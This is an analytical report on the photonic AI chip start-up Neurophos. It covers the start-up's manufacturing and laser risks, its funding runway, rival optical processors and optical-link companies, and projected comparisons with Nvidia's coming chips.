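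Each part has its own manufacturing schedule, so a delay to one can hold up the whole product. Each part also adds a chance of failure. If each of six steps (the three chips, the memory, the lasers and the optical alignment) succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 74 percent of finished packages work. Testing each part before assembly helps, but nobody can fully test the light path until the parts are together. A failure then might mean throwing away expensive memory along with the faulty optics.

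The lasers are another reliability problem. Neurophos's job advertisement for laser development asks for someone who can plan around "long foundry lead times" and keep lasers synchronized as they age. With 20 dB of optical loss and six-bit outputs, each array would need about 12 lasers of 300 milliwatts. A 470-POPS chip, equivalent to four arrays, would need about 48, and a rack of 256 chips would need more than 12,000. At an assumed failure rate of 1 percent a year, the rack would lose a laser every three days.

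That would be manageable if technicians could replace lasers without touching the rest of the OPU. The advertisement mentions delivering light through optical fibers, which is encouraging because it would allow the lasers to sit in separate, replaceable modules. But if one laser synchronizes several others, its failure could stop a whole array.

### What a standard foundry process solves

TechSpot writes that making the modulators with standard CMOS processes, the usual way of making digital chips, eliminates "one of the biggest roadblocks to commercial scale". With these processes, Neurophos doesn't need to build a new factory or introduce exotic materials for the metasurface. It can also order more wafers from an existing supplier if demand grows, and it benefits from decades of work on reducing ordinary defects.

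The advantage applies mainly to the metasurface and the electronics. It does not extend the life of the lasers, hold mirrors in place or make it easier to connect chips from different factories. It only partly solves the yield problem, because a foundry normally guarantees that its transistors work within certain limits, but not that a customer's resonators reflect the right amount of light. Most of the remaining manufacturing risk therefore lies in assembly and testing, which Neurophos has to develop largely for itself.

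### How far $110 million goes

Staff will probably be the largest expense. Neurophos gives its staff growth only as multiples, but Particle.news' *Neurophos Raises $110 Million to Scale Photonic AI Chips* reported that the company planned to hire about 80 people in Austin. If those hires made up all of the fourfold growth, Neurophos grew from about 27 employees in January to 107 in September. Hires in California would make both numbers higher.

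The next table uses an assumed cost of $300,000 a year per employee, including benefits, office space and equipment. In the lean plan, the workforce stays at 107 through the end of 2027. In the larger plan, it doubles to 214 by the end of 2026 and then stays there. The other costs are also assumptions, since Neurophos has not published a budget.

| Expense, January 2026 to December 2027 | Lean plan | Larger plan |
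|---|---|---|
| Staff | $58 million | $94 million |
| Masks and prototype wafers | $10 million | $45 million |
| Design software and licensed circuits | $10 million | $25 million |
| Lasers, packaging, test equipment and the Austin facility | $15 million | $35 million |
| Total | $93 million | $199 million |

Masks are the patterned plates that a factory uses to print a chip's layers. A full set might cost $1 million or $2 million for an older process, but $20 million or more for the most advanced ones. The lean plan uses older processes and prototype wafers shared with other companies. The larger plan includes two advanced mask sets, one for the original chip and one for a corrected version.

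On these assumptions, the Series A covers the lean plan and leaves $17 million, which is less than the price of one advanced mask set. It covers just over half of the larger plan, which is closer to what Neurophos has described. The company expects to keep hiring, and its job advertisements suggest it may use one of TSMC's most advanced processes. With 214 employees, staff alone would cost more than $5 million a month.

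Neither plan includes the first production run. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, the 768 gigabytes of memory in a T100 would cost about $11,500, or $35 million for 3,000 chips. Neurophos would also have to pay for the wafers, lasers and assembly, mostly before customers paid for the finished systems. Deposits from the server pre-sales could help, but the company does not appear to have disclosed their terms or total.

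The $110 million is probably enough to build and test a full-size array, and perhaps to supply a small pilot, but it is very unlikely to pay for production in 2028 as well. Neurophos does not appear to have announced new funding since the Series A, so it will probably have to raise more in 2027, ideally after it has measurements from a full array to show investors.

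## What rival optical and electronic chips have achieved

The optical processors that other groups have built and measured are far slower than Neurophos's planned T100 chip. The best documented one, from the American company Lightmatter, has a peak speed of 65.5 TOPS. The lower of the T100's two ratings is 235 POPS, or 235,000 TOPS.

### Lightmatter's processor and Lightelligence's PACE

Lightmatter and its rival Lightelligence grew out of research on interferometer meshes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and each published a paper on its processor in *Nature* in early 2025.

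Lightmatter's package has four optical cores of 128 by 128, stacked on electronic control chips. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the company puts its power use at 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. The speed fits the formula used earlier for Neurophos, with 500 million input vectors per second:

4 × 2 × 128² × 500 million = 65.5 trillion operations per second

Lightmatter's 65.5 TOPS is also a peak figure, but Lightmatter has built the chip. If Neurophos's 235 POPS comes from two 1,024-wide arrays, its chip needs 32 times as many elements as Lightmatter's processor and must receive vectors 112 times as fast.

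Neurophos is also aiming for much higher efficiency: 348 TOPS per watt, about 420 times the 0.82 that Lightmatter's processor delivers. Making the array eight times as wide should account for a factor of eight. The remaining factor of about 53 has to come from conversions and electronics that use less energy. Lightmatter's 80 watts works out to about 311 picojoules for each pair of input and output conversions, while Neurophos's target allows 5.9. Some of this gap arises because Lightmatter's chip computes at higher precision and its control chips use an older 12-nanometer process. But nobody has published measurements of an optical processor that comes close to Neurophos's efficiency target with its electronics included.

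Lightmatter's chip was much more accurate. It uses a format called adaptive block floating point, in which each block of numbers shares a scaling factor, and it ran the image model ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a test of recognizing small color photographs, the chip reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightmatter's competitor Lightelligence, add that Lightmatter combined the format with extra training for more complex workloads.

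Lightelligence's own processor, PACE, has a single 64-by-64 array. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, the *Nature* paper on PACE, reports a top clock speed of 1 GHz, which would make the peak speed about 8.2 TOPS. The paper emphasizes latency (the delay before an answer appears), which is as short as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. Liu and colleagues report an average precision of 7.61 bits.

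PACE solves a different kind of problem from the one Neurophos has chosen. It was demonstrated mainly on Ising problems, which involve choosing between two values for each of many linked variables to minimize a quantity that depends on all of them. The processor feeds each answer back in as the next input, so a short delay matters more than high throughput, and a little random noise helps it escape poor solutions. Lightelligence says PACE finds solutions about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, was skeptical of a similar claim for an earlier version, telling Cartlidge that a scalable solution would be "sort of like claiming you can do cold fusion".

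### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft, whose venture fund M12 invested in Neurophos, has its own optical computer. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, 16 detectors and 256 weights. Like the Neurophos design, it sends light through open space onto a grid of weights.

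The machine avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital signals that account for most of the OPU's energy use. Its analog electronics take the detectors' signals, apply the steps between multiplications and drive the diodes again. This loop repeats about every 20 nanoseconds until the signals settle, and the machine converts only the final result to digital form. This works for "equilibrium" models, which apply the same layer over and over, but today's large language models mostly use a long series of different layers.

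Kalinin and colleagues tested the machine on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8 percent of the images. With 256 weights and a 20-nanosecond loop, it performs about 0.026 TOPS. It could also handle a network of 4,096 weights by running 16 small models in turn.

Microsoft's projected version would perform 400 POPS at 800 watts with eight-bit weights. This speed also fits the formula (2 × 100 million weights × 2 GHz). Neurophos plans to reach a similar speed with about a fiftieth as many weights and a vector rate 28 times as high. Microsoft's projected efficiency of 500 TOPS per watt is higher than Neurophos's, and at higher precision. But the projected version would be about 16 million times as fast as the laboratory machine. The projection also assumes 25 optical modules, while the paper says elsewhere that 100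 million weights would take 50 unless each module can handle both positive and negative weights.

### Q.ANT's processors

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, has gone furthest in making optical processors available to outside users. In July 2025, Optics and Photonics News' *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World’s First Photonic AI Processor* reported that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich had switched on a Q.ANT server. The server supports 16-bit floating-point numbers and works with PyTorch.

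Q.ANT says its processor can use up to 90 times less power per workload than conventional processors. The article gives no array size, speed or wattage, so readers can't check that ratio. It also describes the processor as computing "without producing heat", which can't be true of the lasers and converters in the server. The center planned to install more units and set up benchmarks across a range of applications. Those benchmarks would be much more useful than the company's ratios.

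In June 2026, Q.ANT ran a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images, and a recurrent neural network on its second-generation processor (Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*). In November it demonstrated a newer version that handles part of a large language model (Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*). The optical part performs Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. A Fourier transform of a given size always uses the same matrix, so this demonstration doesn't test the constant loading of new weights that the OPU would need.

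### Other results from 2026

The strongest published result of 2026, judged by the model it ran, is probably a 16-by-16 optical core made of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties respond quickly to voltage. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes using the core for the matrix operations of BERT-mini, a small language model that sorted news stories into categories. The core performed both the attention products and the multiplications by fixed weights, and its outputs were close to those of the electronic version.

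BERT-mini's basic matrices are 256 by 256, so a core of this size must process each one in 256 tiles. A single Neurophos array could hold 16 such matrices at once. The experiment is good evidence that optical hardware can do attention. Whether the OPU can do so is one of the open questions about it. However, the model tested is thousands of times smaller than those run in data centers.

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, tested a rack-mounted processor from Heidelberg University whose array has nine inputs and three outputs. Its output was noisy, with a typical error of 19.4 percent for a single reading. Averaging four readings reduced the error to 10.9 percent, and further averaging lowered it to a floor of about 3 percent, which came mostly from imprecise weights. With four readings averaged,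 the processor recognized about 98 percent of handwritten digits but only 72 percent of a sample of CIFAR-10 photographs. Loading a new set of weights took 62 milliseconds, mostly because of the control electronics.

Some research chips have much higher speeds. One design, with 256-by-256 units that add up products over time, has a stated throughput of more than 1,000 TOPS. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* describes "PetaOPS-scale" optical computing as already achieved. That scale is about 1 POPS, less than half a percent of Neurophos's lower rating.

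The table compares the main results with Neurophos's targets. Unmarked values are for working hardware. Values marked "calculated" are the array size multiplied by the clock speed, and dashes mark figures left out of the comparison.

| Processor | Array | Speed | Power | Precision | Tasks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four of 128 × 128 | 65.5 TOPS peak | 80 W | 16-bit block format | ResNet, BERT, Atari games |
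| Lightelligence PACE, 2025 | 64 × 64 | 8.2 TOPS (calculated) | — | 7.61 bits | Ising problems |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 16 × 16 | 0.026 TOPS (calculated) | — | 9-bit weights | Small images, curve fitting, optimization |
| Microsoft, future version | 100 million weights | 400,000 TOPS (projected) | 800 W (projected) | 8-bit weights (projected) | None |
| Q.ANT at Leibniz, 2025 | — | — | — | 16-bit (company claim) | — |
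| Heidelberg, 2026 | 9 × 3 | 0.054 TOPS | 2.5 W (projected) | 11% error after averaging | Digits, small photographs |
| Lithium niobate core, 2026 | 16 × 16 | — | — | — | BERT-mini |
| Neurophos, lower rating | 1,024 × 1,024 (target) | 235,000 TOPS (target) | 675 W (target) | FP4 and INT4 (target) | None published |

### Why companies turned to optical links

An optical link carries data between chips as pulses of light, while electronic chips do all the arithmetic. Carrying data is much easier than multiplying with light, which requires preserving the size of every signal. A link's receiver only has to tell a few signal levels apart, and standard error correction can repair occasional mistakes.

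Lightmatter now sells links between chips. In a foreword introducing its 2025 processor, the company called the work a look ahead and wrote, "Today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips." The processor had already run real AI models, and Lightmatter had built servers that could each hold eight of the processors, a stage Neurophos has not publicly reached.

The decision made commercial sense. Lightmatter's company timeline, *Building What Comes Next*, puts its valuation at $4.4 billion in 2024, when the industry increasingly saw optical links as essential to larger AI systems. Harris had given Cartlidge a technical reason by January 2023. Lightmatter's founders set out to build optical processors but realized they "would hit a wall" because they could not feed data to the chip fast enough. Harris still thought optical computing was worth pursuing, as a harder problem with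 a bigger payoff.

Lightelligence has kept both businesses, but its emphasis has also changed. In July 2026 it argued that the industry's biggest challenge had shifted from making faster chips to moving data across large groups of GPUs, according to Li (2026), in *WAIC 2026*.

Salience Labs, a British company, moved further from its original plan. It started with a processor that stored weights in a material whose transparency changes when it melts and resets. Its founder, Harish Bhaskaran, told Cartlidge to expect a prototype by the end of 2023 and a commercial device a couple of years later. Instead, in October 2026 the company raised $125 million for optical switches, which direct a beam from one fiber to another without converting the signal to electrical form (Stanciuc, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*). Salience had already shown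 a 64-port switch but named no customer when it announced the funding. Bhaskaran's earlier comments suggest why the processor was difficult. He said it was unclear whether a small device would perform as well at larger scales, and that connecting the optics to the electronics that set the weights was still "a huge research question".

Luminous Computing, in California, had raised about $125 million by January 2023. According to its marketing material, it had switched from optical computing to chip-to-chip links around three years before, earlier still. It then planned to build an AI supercomputer from electronic chips connected by light. Cartlidge's article does not give the reasons for the switch because the company declined to provide any details. Press reports name Bill Gates among Luminous's early investors, which makes it a precedent for Neurophos. Its history shows that his backing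 is weak evidence that a company's original optical processor will reach the market.

### Were the arrays too small?

Bowen blames the size of earlier companies' components, which he says kept their arrays small and forced them to move too much data in and out of memory. An independent paper, *All-optical temporal integration*, also attributes the difficulty of building arrays larger than 64 by 64 to the size of optical components, as well as to the light they lose. The 2026 survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an analysis which found that optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches, where there are enough multiplications to offset the fixed energy used for conversion.

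Lightmatter's results also fit the earlier estimate that conversion energy alone would match the energy of a digital multiplication at a width of about 290. Its cores are well below that width, at 128. Nvidia's B200 GPU is rated at 2,250 TOPS and 1,000 watts in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it about 34 times as fast as Lightmatter's processor and nearly three times as efficient.

The companies mostly gave other reasons. Huaiyu Meng of Lightelligence said the company broke up its original mesh because the delicate phases were too hard to maintain and a fault in one interferometer was hard to isolate. That agrees with Bowen's criticism of meshes, but the problem is control as well as size. Mark Wade of Ayar Labs, which has made optical links from the start, said the company chose them because moving data between processors would be a bigger bottleneck than the processors' own speed. A larger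 optical array would not ease that bottleneck.

Harris's "wall" is the most serious problem for Neurophos. A wider array needs less data at a given speed, but Neurophos also plans a huge increase in speed. Even with the wider array, its 235-POPS chip would take in about 115 trillion input values per second, 448 times as many as the 256 billion for Lightmatter's processor. If Lightmatter struggled to supply its chip with data, Neurophos faces a harder version of the same problem.

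Ryan Hamerly, an optical-computing researcher, argued to Cartlidge that the wavelength of light will always keep optical components less densely packed than electronic ones. Neurophos doesn't need to match the density of transistors, because each optical element does the work of a whole multiplier. But it does need small elements that work well together, and recent research shows these can be hard to make. *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes 2-by-2 optical matrices measuring 9.6 by 4.8 micrometers, or about 12 square micrometers per weight, half the area reported for a Neurophos element. But the weights were fixed when the chip was made, each device lost about two-thirds of the light, and the effective precision was 3.32 bits. The largest matrix that Wu and colleagues built from these devices was 4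 by 4.

Bowen is probably right that small arrays made earlier optical processors uncompetitive. But a large array might not have kept those companies making processors, because optical links were easier to build and had customers waiting. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia already uses optical switches in its Rubin platform. Other companies are still developing chips that compute with light. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* reports that a British public research agency will install a three-dimensional optical inference system from the start-up Lumai.

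### What investors backed in 2026

Most of the money invested in "photonic" AI companies in 2026 was for moving data. Olix, a London start-up, raised $312 million in August at a valuation of $3.3 billion, up from about $1 billion in February, according to *A 25-year-old’s UK chip startup Olix triples to $3.3bn* (Dina, 2026). The investors included the chip designer Arm and the British government.

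Olix's product by August was the DX-1, a chip for decode, while Neurophos is concentrating on prefill. The DX-1 stores a model in SRAM, and SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026) describes light as connecting these chips to one another through many fairly slow channels. Olix is easy to mistake for a direct competitor of Neurophos because SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that its chip was called the Optical Tensor Processing Unit, a name that suggests light does the arithmetic.

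Volantis, in San Francisco, raised $88 million in October to connect processors to their memory with light. It plans its first deliveries in 2027. The company is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on models with more than 20 trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference* that these figures are design goals, not measurements.

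| Company | Money raised or disclosed in 2026 | What the light does |
|---|---|---|
| Neurophos | $110 million | Multiplies matrices |
| Olix | $220 million and $312 million | Links processors |
| Volantis | $88 million | Links processors to memory |
| Salience Labs | $125 million | Routes data through switches |
| Ayar Labs | $650 million by September | Links processors |
| Lumilens | More than $700 million | Links equipment in data centers |

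The five other companies raised about $2.1 billion in total, or 19 times the Neurophos round. That total somewhat overstates the preference for links, since much of Olix's money will pay for an electronic processor and Lumilens may have raised some of its money earlier. Nordqvist (2026) says in *Ayar Labs adds $150 million to bring optical links closer* that Ayar's latest money will help it prepare for large-scale manufacturing. Lumilens is further ahead, with equipment already going into a large operator's working data centers.

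Public investors are enthusiastic too. Lightelligence raised 2.53 billion Hong Kong dollars, about $320 million, when it listed in Hong Kong in April, and its shares closed the first day up 384 percent. *Lightelligence IPO Surges 383% in Hong Kong Debut* (Chen, 2026) also reports that Nvidia has committed at least $6.5 billion to photonics companies since March, with optical switches as the near-term aim. The article comes from a minor site, so the Nvidia total needs confirmation. If the total is roughly right, the largest maker of AI chips is spending heavily on using light to connect its GPUs, and the amount is far larger than Neurophos's $110 million round.

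### The Nvidia chip of 2028

Neurophos usually compares its T100 chip with Nvidia's B200 or with Rubin, Nvidia's current generation. The T100 would be 13 times as fast as Rubin. When it ships in 2028, however, its main competitor should be Rubin Ultra. Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, but the Kyber rack designed for it has since been delayed to 2028. The following generation, Feynman, is also on Nvidia's roadmap for 2028.

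At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia rated Rubin Ultra at 100 petaFLOPS in FP4, twice Rubin's rating. It described a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages that would deliver 15 exaFLOPS and draw about 600 kilowatts. These specifications may have changed along with the rack, but they are good enough for a rough comparison.

The equivalent rating for Rubin turned out to be for sparse computation, and its dense speed is 30 percent lower. If the same is true of Rubin Ultra, each package would deliver about 70 POPS and the rack about 10,500, or 17.5 TOPS per watt. Neurophos's eight-OPU server would deliver 200 TOPS per watt if it met its target of 2,000 POPS at 10 kilowatts.

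Nvidia does not appear to have published an FP4 speed for Feynman. The second row of the table assumes that Feynman doubles Rubin Ultra's speed and efficiency, which would be a fairly ordinary generational improvement. The slower T100 speed is the 250 POPS per OPU that Neurophos's server figures imply.

| Nvidia generation | Dense FP4 speed | T100's lead at 470 POPS | T100's lead at 250 POPS | Neurophos server's efficiency lead |
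|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra (estimated) | 70 POPS | 6.7× | 3.6× | 11× |
| Feynman (assumed) | 140 POPS | 3.4× | 1.8× | 5.7× |

The tenfold lead over Rubin that TechSpot reports is based on Nvidia's sparse ratings. By those ratings, the T100 would be 4.7 times as fast as Rubin Ultra. Comparing speed per package is slightly unfair, since part of Nvidia's gain comes from joining more silicon together and using more power. Efficiency matters more to a data center with a fixed supply of electricity, and an efficiency lead of 6 to 11 times would still be very valuable.

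That would be true only if Neurophos met every one of its targets on time. If the OPU used twice as much power as planned and kept its optical core busy only half the time, an 11-fold lead would shrink to less than threefold. This doesn't account for any shortfall in Nvidia's chips. A lead that small might not persuade customers to adopt unfamiliar hardware and software. A year's delay would also hurt Neurophos more than it would hurt a company with an established product, because customers would then normally compare the OPU with Feynman.

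Rubin Ultra would also outperform the T100 in decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Based on Nvidia's 2025 figures, each Rubin Ultra package would have about 32 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 20 for the T100.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

Cerebras, an American company, runs inference on a processor the size of an entire silicon wafer. The processor has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to SiliconANGLE, so many models can run without HBM. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 35 gigabytes, which would leave 9 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

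The advantage is bandwidth. Cerebras rates its on-chip memory at 21 petabytes per second, about 1,000 times the bandwidth of the T100's HBM. A chip has to read every weight of such a model once to generate one token. The T100 could therefore generate at most about 570 tokens per second for a single conversation, however fast its optical core was. A Cerebras chip's memory allows a far higher rate, but in practice other delays limit the chip first.

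Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX also uses large amounts of SRAM to speed up decode. These chips would compete with the GPUs that Bowen wants to pair with the T100, and could be paired with it instead. They make it harder for Neurophos to expand from prefill into the rest of inference, because existing electronic chips are better suited to decode than the T100 would be.
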